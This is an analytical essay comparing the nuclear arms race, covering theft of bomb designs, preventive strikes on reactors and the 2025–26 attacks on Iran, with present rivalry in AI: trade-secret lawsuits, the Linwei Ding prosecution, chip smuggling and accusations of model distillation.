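In August 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with one atomic bomb each, while the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. The nuclear race that followed is the closest precedent for a race for a decisive technology, because a finished bomb could quickly change what one state could do to another. Governments have stolen designs, wrecked equipment, killed scientists and bombed reactors to catch up or to keep others out. In some of the most important cases, they tolerated the rival's bomb instead.

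### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union was behind and relied on a crash programme helped by theft. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, described the design of the Nagasaki bomb to Soviet agents in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately passed on similar information, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of building a bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely copied the American design.

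Historians usually estimate that the theft saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It could not save more because, even with the design from Fuchs, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce enough plutonium.

The spying began in 1941, before anyone had a bomb, so fear of the American monopoly cannot explain why it started, though it helps to explain the urgency after Hiroshima. A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who belonged to another spy ring. These penalties barely affected the Soviet Union, which kept the bomb design. The threat of prison was a weak deterrent for Fuchs and Hall, who acted out of political conviction. Hall later said he had feared what an American monopoly might lead to.

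Some Americans wanted to use the United States' nuclear lead before it disappeared. Early in 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, argued that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The idea of preventive war became widespread among planners, according to the military historian Gian Gentile. It clashed with the belief that Americans do not strike first, so leaders who favoured it often spoke about it cryptically.

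The American debate over preventive war grew sharper after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that worry about the shifting nuclear balance shaped American policy from 1949 to 1954, and that officials took preventive war more seriously than historians had assumed. The title refers to an advantage that loses its value over time. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned his speech, and a few days later the air force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week. The Eisenhower administration formally rejected preventive war in late 1954.

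The main practical reason for restraint was that the United States could not expect a quick victory. It had only 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. According to the historian David Holloway, a military committee concluded in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. Soviet troops could still have advanced into western Europe.

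By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, but the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb. The United States was becoming better able to win a preventive war just as it lost the chance to prevent a Soviet bomb. A government in that position can always find a reason to wait. The American delay also reflected a wrong forecast, since intelligence analysts had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

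The Soviet army gave Stalin some protection while he caught up. In June 1948 he cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and moved bombers to Britain, but it did not use its nuclear monopoly to force the Soviet Union to back down at once. Stalin eventually lifted the blockade without driving the Western powers out. He had taken a considerable risk against the world's only nuclear power, which suggests he did not regard its lead as decisive.

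The two governments had also discussed ending the race. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control nuclear materials and inspect every country, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each proposal required one side to trust the other during the transition, and neither government accepted that risk.

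### China, 1960 to 1969

China was far behind the United States when Mao Zedong ordered a bomb programme in January 1955, during a confrontation over islands near Taiwan. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that Mao thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing. A second crisis in 1958 and the American nuclear weapons then on Taiwan strengthened his view. The Soviet Union helped at first and promised a sample bomb, but the arrangement began to collapse in 1959 and the Soviets never delivered the bomb.

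One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was "likely to be historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". His officials worried less about a Chinese attack on the United States than about how a test would affect the rest of Asia. A 1961 State Department report predicted that a test would make communism look like the winning side, so that China's neighbours might move away from the United States.

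Kennedy first sought Soviet help against China's nuclear program, raising it with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961. His government tried again in 1963, but Khrushchev was not interested. Kennedy also wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants. American officials then made contingency plans for air attacks and talked to Taiwan's leaders about covert action, including a possible commando raid.

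Accounts differ on how close the United States came to acting. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson show from declassified documents that Bundy himself had led the effort, passed Kennedy's instructions to the CIA and approached Soviet diplomats. But contingency planning does not prove that Kennedy had decided to attack, and historians still disagree about what he meant his envoy to propose to Khrushchev in July 1963.

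The American government had explored the use of force before anyone had carefully studied what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, studied the question in late 1963 and concluded that it would change little. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) reports that Johnson expected the same small border wars and support for revolutions that the United States already faced. He thought that even long-range Chinese missiles would not remove the enormous American advantage. An American attack would also have confirmed China's reason for wanting the bomb. The State Department recognised that China wanted it to deter an attack on its own territory, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

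Johnson's work also drew attention to the political damage that acting without the Soviet Union could do. Bundy was still drawn to using force, but President Lyndon Johnson faced an election in November 1964 and did not want a confrontation. China tested its bomb on 16 October. American officials went on discussing an attack for some months, but the most senior would now consider one only if China first committed a major act of aggression. Instead, they tried to slow the programme by restricting trade.

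An attack might well have failed. A bomb can use plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or uranium enriched to about 90 per cent uranium-235, an explosive form of the element. American analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium, but the test showed that it had used uranium. Bombing the suspected plutonium plants could have left the source of the explosive untouched.

Five years later the Soviet Union considered an attack on China. The Soviets had far more nuclear weapons, but China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and had an enormous army on a long shared border. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants. Other hints of an attack appeared in the press.

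China's leaders took the Soviet threats seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and agree to border talks they had refused for months, but they kept their nuclear programme. Historians do not know whether Soviet leaders meant to attack or only to frighten China into negotiating. The Soviets had good reasons to hesitate. Some Chinese weapons might have survived an attack, the Soviet army might have had to fight a long war in Asia, and the United States had made clear that it did not want to see China crushed.

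### Pakistan's stolen centrifuges

Pakistan had the clearest reason of the states in this section to think it was losing. India defeated it in 1971 and helped its eastern half break away as Bangladesh, then tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, was working in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European maker of centrifuges for enriching uranium. He offered his services to Pakistan's government after the Indian test and returned home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers.

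A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. He became a national hero in Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His theft also made the technology much easier for others to obtain, because his network later sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. As with Fuchs, the government that received the secrets gained a lot and was hardly punished.

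India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but held back. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January, even in years when they were close to war. The lists are not public and may be incomplete. Even so, each side has something to lose by attacking, because its own plants are also in range and the agreement protects them.

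### Iraq and Syria

Israel had nuclear weapons by the late 1960s, though it has never acknowledged them, and wanted to remain the only country in the region with them. It feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a research reactor France was building near Baghdad, to make plutonium. In 1979 an explosion in France damaged parts of the reactor before delivery, and in 1980 an Egyptian scientist working for Iraq was killed in his Paris hotel. Many observers suspect Israel in both cases, but it has not claimed responsibility for either. Iran bombed the site in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started up.

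Israel faced few consequences for the raid. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned it in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The resolution said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution and delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel, but resumed shipments within months.

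Many people concluded that the raid had worked. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and in 1991 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, credited the raid with making the war to expel Iraq much easier. On this view, Israel delayed the Iraqi bomb long enough for another war to end the programme.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor and started one because of it. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route, and the new programme wasted a great deal of effort. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who defected in the 1990s, claimed that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid, although former colleagues dispute much of his account.

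The dispute over Israel's destruction of the reactor is about what Iraq would have done with it. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed an attempt to make it. Supporters of the raid reply that Saddam Hussein could have expelled them. The raid made a bomb harder to get if he would have sought one anyway, but it may have persuaded him to seek one if he had not yet decided.

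Iraq's defeat in 1991 ended its nuclear programme. Inspectors then found and dismantled a much larger effort than Western intelligence had known about, much of which had survived weeks of bombing. Israel's 1981 raid had delayed Iraq, but without the war over Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen, Iraq might still have finished a bomb in secret.

Syria responded differently after Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. American officials identified the building as a reactor built with North Korean help. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than a decade, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and is not known to have rebuilt it. The country had little nuclear expertise of its own, and a civil war began there in 2011.

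### Sabotage, killings and an agreement in Iran

Iran denies seeking a bomb, but by the early 2000s it had a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and American intelligence believed it had worked on weapon designs until 2003. Israel and the United States, both far ahead of Iran, first tried to slow the programme covertly. The Stuxnet computer worm appears to have put about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of action. The New York Times reported that the two countries had created it together, but neither has officially confirmed this.

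Obama administration officials privately estimated that this sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Other experts thought that estimate too high, since Iran soon replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. The code did less damage than an air raid would have, but it killed no one and did not start a war.

Between 2010 and 2012 attackers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists, and in November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. The effect of these deaths on the nuclear programme is hard to measure, because a large programme has other experts and written records. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering higher enrichment and fewer inspections. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, its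 highest level yet. Sabotage was probably not the only cause, because Iran may also have wanted bargaining power in talks with the United States.

The 2015 agreement was the main alternative to force. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted extensive inspections, limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent and cut its stockpile by about 98 per cent. The American government estimated that if Iran broke the agreement, it would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. No earlier attack on Iran had produced such a large and well-documented delay.

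President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits. In May 2025 American military intelligence thought Iran could probably make enough uranium for a first bomb in less than a week, although building the weapon would take longer. Iran had given up most of its stockpile and still lost the benefits it received in exchange, so it has less reason to trust later American promises.

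### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found that Iran had failed to meet its inspection obligations. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined on 22 June by attacking three nuclear sites.

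Israel said Iran was racing for a bomb. The American intelligence director had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, though its stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Israel also had an unusually good opportunity to attack, because in 2024 it had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iranian air defences. Iran fired hundreds of missiles in reply and killed around 30 people in Israel, far fewer than Israeli planners had once feared.

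Official estimates of the damage varied widely within days:

| Who made the estimate | Expected setback |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Programme "obliterated" |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |
| CIA director | Years to rebuild several key sites |
| Pentagon, early July | One to two years |
| American military intelligence, first assessment | A few months |
| IAEA director general | Possibly months until some enrichment could resume |

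These estimates measured different things. A strike can destroy an enrichment plant that would take years to replace and still leave a stockpile that a small hidden plant could finish enriching. Those who ordered the strikes also had an interest in calling them a success. The first military assessment was preliminary and made with low confidence.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) concludes that the attacks affected seven facilities that had held nuclear material. The agency's inspectors estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the bombing began. The early stages of enrichment take most of the work, so this material needs little more to reach weapons grade. It contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as about enough for one weapon, so further enrichment could yield material for ten.

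The strikes seem to have stopped enrichment at the known plants. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials said later in 2025 that the damage had ended enrichment, but the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived. Inspectors had not been able to check either point.

### From the strikes to the war of 2026

In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board demanded fuller information. When the agency asked again early in 2026, Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Meanwhile, satellite images showed regular traffic near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored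 much of its most highly enriched uranium.

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, Western governments and the IAEA believed that most of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was still intact, and Washington wanted Iran to surrender it. On 28 February, about eight months after their first campaign, the United States and Israel judged another one necessary and attacked again.

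The second campaign was much longer, but satellite images show limited additional damage to nuclear sites. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, a material some reactors need. Something also struck a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr nuclear power station. Shafaq News reported that after three months of war the IAEA had made no major change to its overall assessment of the programme. The agency had no access to the bombed sites, so its largely unchanged assessment does not prove that the attacks achieved little.

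Claims about the damage to Iran's other weapons now look doubtful. The White House announced in April that American forces had destroyed more than 85 per cent of the country's defence industry. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, American intelligence estimated with low confidence that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. A former American defence official thought Iran had completely rebuilt its arsenal between the two wars.

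Those missiles now help protect Iran. The heaviest fighting subsided in April, but Iran has continued to attack American bases in the Gulf. According to Yeni Şafak's *Iran retains an estimated 1,500-2,500 missiles, WSJ reports*, Gulf governments have warned against another offensive because they fear retaliation, while Israel wants further attacks. The United States has so far relied on sanctions and a blockade. The war has also endangered nuclear plants outside Iran. On 17 May a drone damaged electrical equipment at the United Arab Emirates' Barakah nuclear power station, which then needed backup generators, according to the IAEA (2026).

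### What inspectors can no longer see

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November 2026 they had made only two visits in three months, both to Bushehr, which played no part in the dispute over enrichment. They could not locate Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. They also did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

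According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at a single site, enough for four or five weapons after further enrichment. In September the agency's board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any penalty. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution.

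The Iranian news site Tabnak published *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's November report, and stressed that the inspectors' inability to rule out diversion does not prove that Iran has diverted anything. This is correct, but it will not reassure Israel. In models of secret weapons programmes, such doubt can be enough to provoke an attack.

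Iran has a motive to keep inspectors out even if it is not building a weapon, because their findings could help an enemy choose targets. It accuses the United States and Israel of using inspections as legal cover for attacks. In November, the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran said the offer might tempt inspectors to spy. The United States had bombed some of the sites it wanted inspected. On 19 November, it joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" and insisting that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

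The length of the delay is uncertain. Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than 40 years, said in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that the attacks had slowed Iran substantially but might delay it by no more than another two or three years. He believes Iran still has the knowledge, the people and most of the equipment it needs. This is one expert's judgement, but it is consistent with what happened in Iraq. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues that a raid may stop a programme temporarily, but a state with advanced nuclear skills can respond by moving its work underground, while the attacker feels safer than it is.

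### When states attacked and when they held back

The table compares the main cases in which a state attacked a rival's programme or seriously considered it.

| Possible attacker and target | Choice | Likely retaliation | Chance of stopping the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Restraint | Invasion of western Europe | Poor: few bombs and a vast country |
| United States, China, 1963–64 | Restraint | Mostly political | Uncertain: analysts misunderstood the programme |
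| Soviet Union, China, 1969 | Threats | A long land war and perhaps nuclear strikes | Uncertain: China already had weapons |
| Israel, Iraq, 1981 | Air raid | Weak: Iraq was fighting Iran | Good in the short term: one exposed reactor |
| Israel, Syria, 2007 | Air raid | Moderate, and secrecy made it less likely | Good: one reactor and little local expertise |
| Israel and United States, Iran, 2025 | Air campaign | Serious, but weaker than before | Mixed: buried plants and movable uranium |

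Attackers acted when they expected to survive the retaliation and knew of a target that mattered, and neither condition was enough on its own. The United States could have survived anything China did in 1964, but it lacked good intelligence and then decided it could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Israel probably regarded an Iraqi bomb as a much greater danger, since a few nuclear explosions could have destroyed a country its size. Each government's fear of the finished weapon therefore seems to explain its decision as much as the military odds do.

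Visible nuclear programmes were easier to attack. The location of Iraq's Osirak reactor was public knowledge because France was building it openly. After Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, Iraq hid and dispersed its work, and Iran later built its second enrichment plant inside a mountain. Each successful attack on a visible site gave other governments a reason to conceal theirs, which made attacks, inspections and agreements harder.

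The states that chose theft were behind and had people inside the leader's laboratories or factories. Theft suited them because it improved their position and they didn't have to defeat a stronger enemy. The victim also rarely found out in time to respond. Theft left their rival's weapons in place, but once they had their own bomb, they no longer needed to eliminate those weapons.

Most of the attackers, by contrast, were stronger states protecting a lead. They were declining in the bargaining models' sense, because a new nuclear power would have reduced what they could obtain by force. But they had air superiority and nuclear weapons, and a failed attack would have left them no weaker than before. They could therefore try again, as Israel and the United States did in Iran. A party that is already losing may lack both the means to attack and the time to try again.

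Attacks by the weaker side were rare and had little effect. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed in February 1991, when it was already losing a war to the United States and its allies. The Soviet Union, China and Pakistan spent their most vulnerable years building their own bombs, which they could do because the leader's bomb did not prevent them from finishing. Their restraint before 1949, 1964 and 1998 is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if the first nuclear power had been able to disarm every rival immediately, since catching up later would then have been useless.

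## What rivals in AI have done so far

The AI race has led to lawsuits, prosecutions and diplomatic protests, but there is no public evidence that any government has attacked a rival's AI programme to keep it from winning. Most of the accusations concern stolen files, smuggled chips and the copying of a competitor's models. Some have led to convictions, while others have failed in court. Even the proven cases don't show that the offender acted because it expected to lose, since companies and states that are winning also steal.

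### Waymo against Uber

Uber, the ride-hailing company, began developing self-driving cars about six years after Google. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told Business Insider in 2016 that Uber would not survive if another company developed them first and offered much cheaper rides. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's project, sent Kalanick a text message describing a race in which second place was the first loser. The message came out in a later lawsuit.

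Levandowski left Google in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving lorry company that Uber agreed to buy that August. In February 2017 Waymo, which had grown out of Google's project, sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had taken more than 14,000 files, including designs for lidar, the laser sensors that help a driverless car detect its surroundings. According to IndustryWeek, Waymo claimed that he and Uber had made the plan together in 2015. Uber argued that he might well have taken files, but that it had never used any of Waymo's technology.

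The companies settled on 9 February 2018, after less than a week of trial, so no jury decided whether Uber had used the files. A source at Uber told KQED that Waymo had first asked for $1 billion in cash. Waymo accepted 0.34 per cent of Uber's shares, worth about $245 million at Uber's official valuation, or $184 million at the price the investor SoftBank had just paid. Uber also promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Fortune (2018) reported that Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, still denied that any secrets had reached Uber.

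Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 offences in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one count of stealing a trade secret, and they dropped the rest. In August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499.22. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

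Fear of defeat explains Uber's part in the affair better than Levandowski's. When he copied the files, he worked for the leader, Google, which had paid him about $120 million, and he wanted to run his own company. Uber was behind. Investigators working on its purchase of Otto found that Levandowski still had Google files, but Uber, which had already agreed to protect him against some of the claims Google might bring, completed the deal. A company with less to fear might have abandoned it, although buyers in ordinary takeovers accept legal risks too.

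The settlement cost Uber 0.34 per cent of its shares, which was little for a company that thought its survival was at stake. If losing the race would have wiped out Uber's value, anything that raised its chance of survival by a third of a percentage point was worth that much. But Uber had exaggerated the danger. It sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, stayed in business and now offers rides in Waymo's cars in several American cities.

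### Lawsuits between AI companies

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees to obtain secrets about xAI's chatbot, Grok, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She found that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI induced the employees to steal anything, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*).

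xAI tried again with a complaint that focused on an engineer OpenAI had tried to recruit. On 15 June Lin dismissed this version too and did not allow another. She reasoned that asking a recruit to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. OpenAI said that the engineer had never worked for it and that it neither wanted nor possessed xAI's secrets (Konduparty (2026) reports both statements). In July it asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees.

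The ruling cleared OpenAI but did not decide whether the engineer took anything. In February the FBI was investigating whether he had stolen trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit, according to a lawyer quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Even if he had, the case would not fit the idea that parties steal when they are losing, because OpenAI was ahead of xAI.

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, alleging that the employees had used its trade secrets to help OpenAI develop consumer devices. Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI and the two employees denied the allegations.

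On 27 November OpenAI countersued Apple, accusing it of obtaining documents about a new device by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denied this. By OpenAI's count, 400 people have moved to it from Apple (*OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled. The dispute is over devices, and selling the better one would not give either company a decisive advantage.

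Such disputes are common in California partly because the state does not enforce noncompete agreements. Engineers who move to a competitor may take their skills and general experience, but not confidential files. A rich company that is behind can therefore get much of a rival's knowledge lawfully, by offering the rival's engineers higher pay, instead of stealing it.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

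Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company while still at Google, and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

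In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count, compared with 10 for trade secret theft, and requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft (Courthouse News quotes the order).

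In August Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that China's government would benefit. The timing probably hurt the prosecution, because Ding didn't apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai or write of helping China to match international computing power until late 2023, months after the copying. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* adds that his alleged connections were to Chinese companies, not the state.

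On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that he did not intend to use them to benefit his company or China. Ding is appealing, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions.

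The American government also acted against Ding's alleged backers. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

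Ding seems to have acted out of personal ambition. The Wire China (2026), which followed the trial, reports that he dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur and pitched his company on a stage in Beijing. He began copying files six months before the release of ChatGPT set off the current race. A country that is behind can still attract stolen technology without ordering the theft, and China's lag may have had this effect, because knowledge of Google's systems was worth more in a country that had nothing as good.

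American prosecutors have failed to prove a state's involvement before. They charged Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, with conspiring to steal an American company's memory-chip designs, but a judge acquitted it after a trial without a jury, according to the Daily Journal. The acquittal means only that the evidence fell short of the criminal standard, but without a conviction the case is not a clear example of a state company stealing to catch up.

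### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The chips are easy to smuggle because they are small for their value. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, but not the company, over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. The Next Web reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have also detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation.

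On the day the Justice Department announced the guilty pleas, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Whether selling the chip to China was a crime therefore depended on American policy at the time and on whether the seller had a licence. Chinese law does not require buyers in China to follow the American rules, but an American court can still punish a buyer who takes part in smuggling.

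Smugglers profit from each chip they sell, whoever wins the AI race, but their customers' motives are less clear. A laboratory that expects its country to lose would want the chips, but so would a profitable company that wants the best hardware. Chinese buyers are willing to pay more than the ordinary price, which shows that the export controls hurt them but doesn't show that they fear a decisive defeat.

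### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends one AI model, the teacher, a large number of questions, records its answers and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student learns some of the teacher's skills at a fraction of the original cost, without receiving the teacher's weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

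In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House later accused China of distillation on an "industrial scale" and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese officials rejected the accusation. DeepSeek had answered a similar complaint from OpenAI in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, saying it had not deliberately trained its base model on answers from OpenAI's models, though some web pages in its training data contained them.

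Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and no court has tested them. They measure how much the companies queried Anthropic's models, not how much the companies' own models improved. A model trained only on another model's answers usually remains weaker than that model, so distillation suits a company that wants to follow the leader closely. To overtake the leader, the company would still need its own research and computing power.

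American researchers have distilled models too. In March 2023 a team at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The team restricted it to non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models. The low cost was reason enough to use the method, even though the team was not trying to win a race.

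### What the law forbids

The table gives the usual position under American law for the conduct described so far.

| Conduct | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Hiring a rival's engineer and asking about past work | Lawful |
| Using published research, or distilling one's own model | Lawful |
| Distilling another company's model against its terms of use | Breach of contract |
| Using false identities to do so | Breach of contract, and possibly fraud |
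| Taking confidential files that qualify as trade secrets | Crime, and grounds for a lawsuit |
| Taking them to benefit a foreign government | More serious crime |
| Knowingly exporting controlled chips without a licence | Crime |

The law on distillation is the least settled. American copyright law gives the owner of the teacher model little protection because it covers only works with a human author. The owner can sue for breach of contract, but a judgment is hard to enforce against a company in China. In practice, the owner closes the company's accounts, and the company may open new ones. This penalty is far too small to deter a company that values what it learns, whether or not it expects to lose the race.

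### Iran's strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second bombing campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), AWS confirmed that the attacks had damaged the buildings and cut power, and that fire-suppression systems had caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

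That explanation has nothing to do with an AI race. Iran was retaliating against a country that was bombing it, and it had no leading AI laboratory and no prospect of building one. The three data centres served ordinary commercial customers, and American companies train most of their leading models in the United States, so destroying all three would have done little to change who was ahead.

The stated reason matters legally because a state at war may attack a building only if the building makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and damaging it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that processed military intelligence might qualify, but one that served only banks and shops would not. Iran published no proof that would settle the question for Bahrain.

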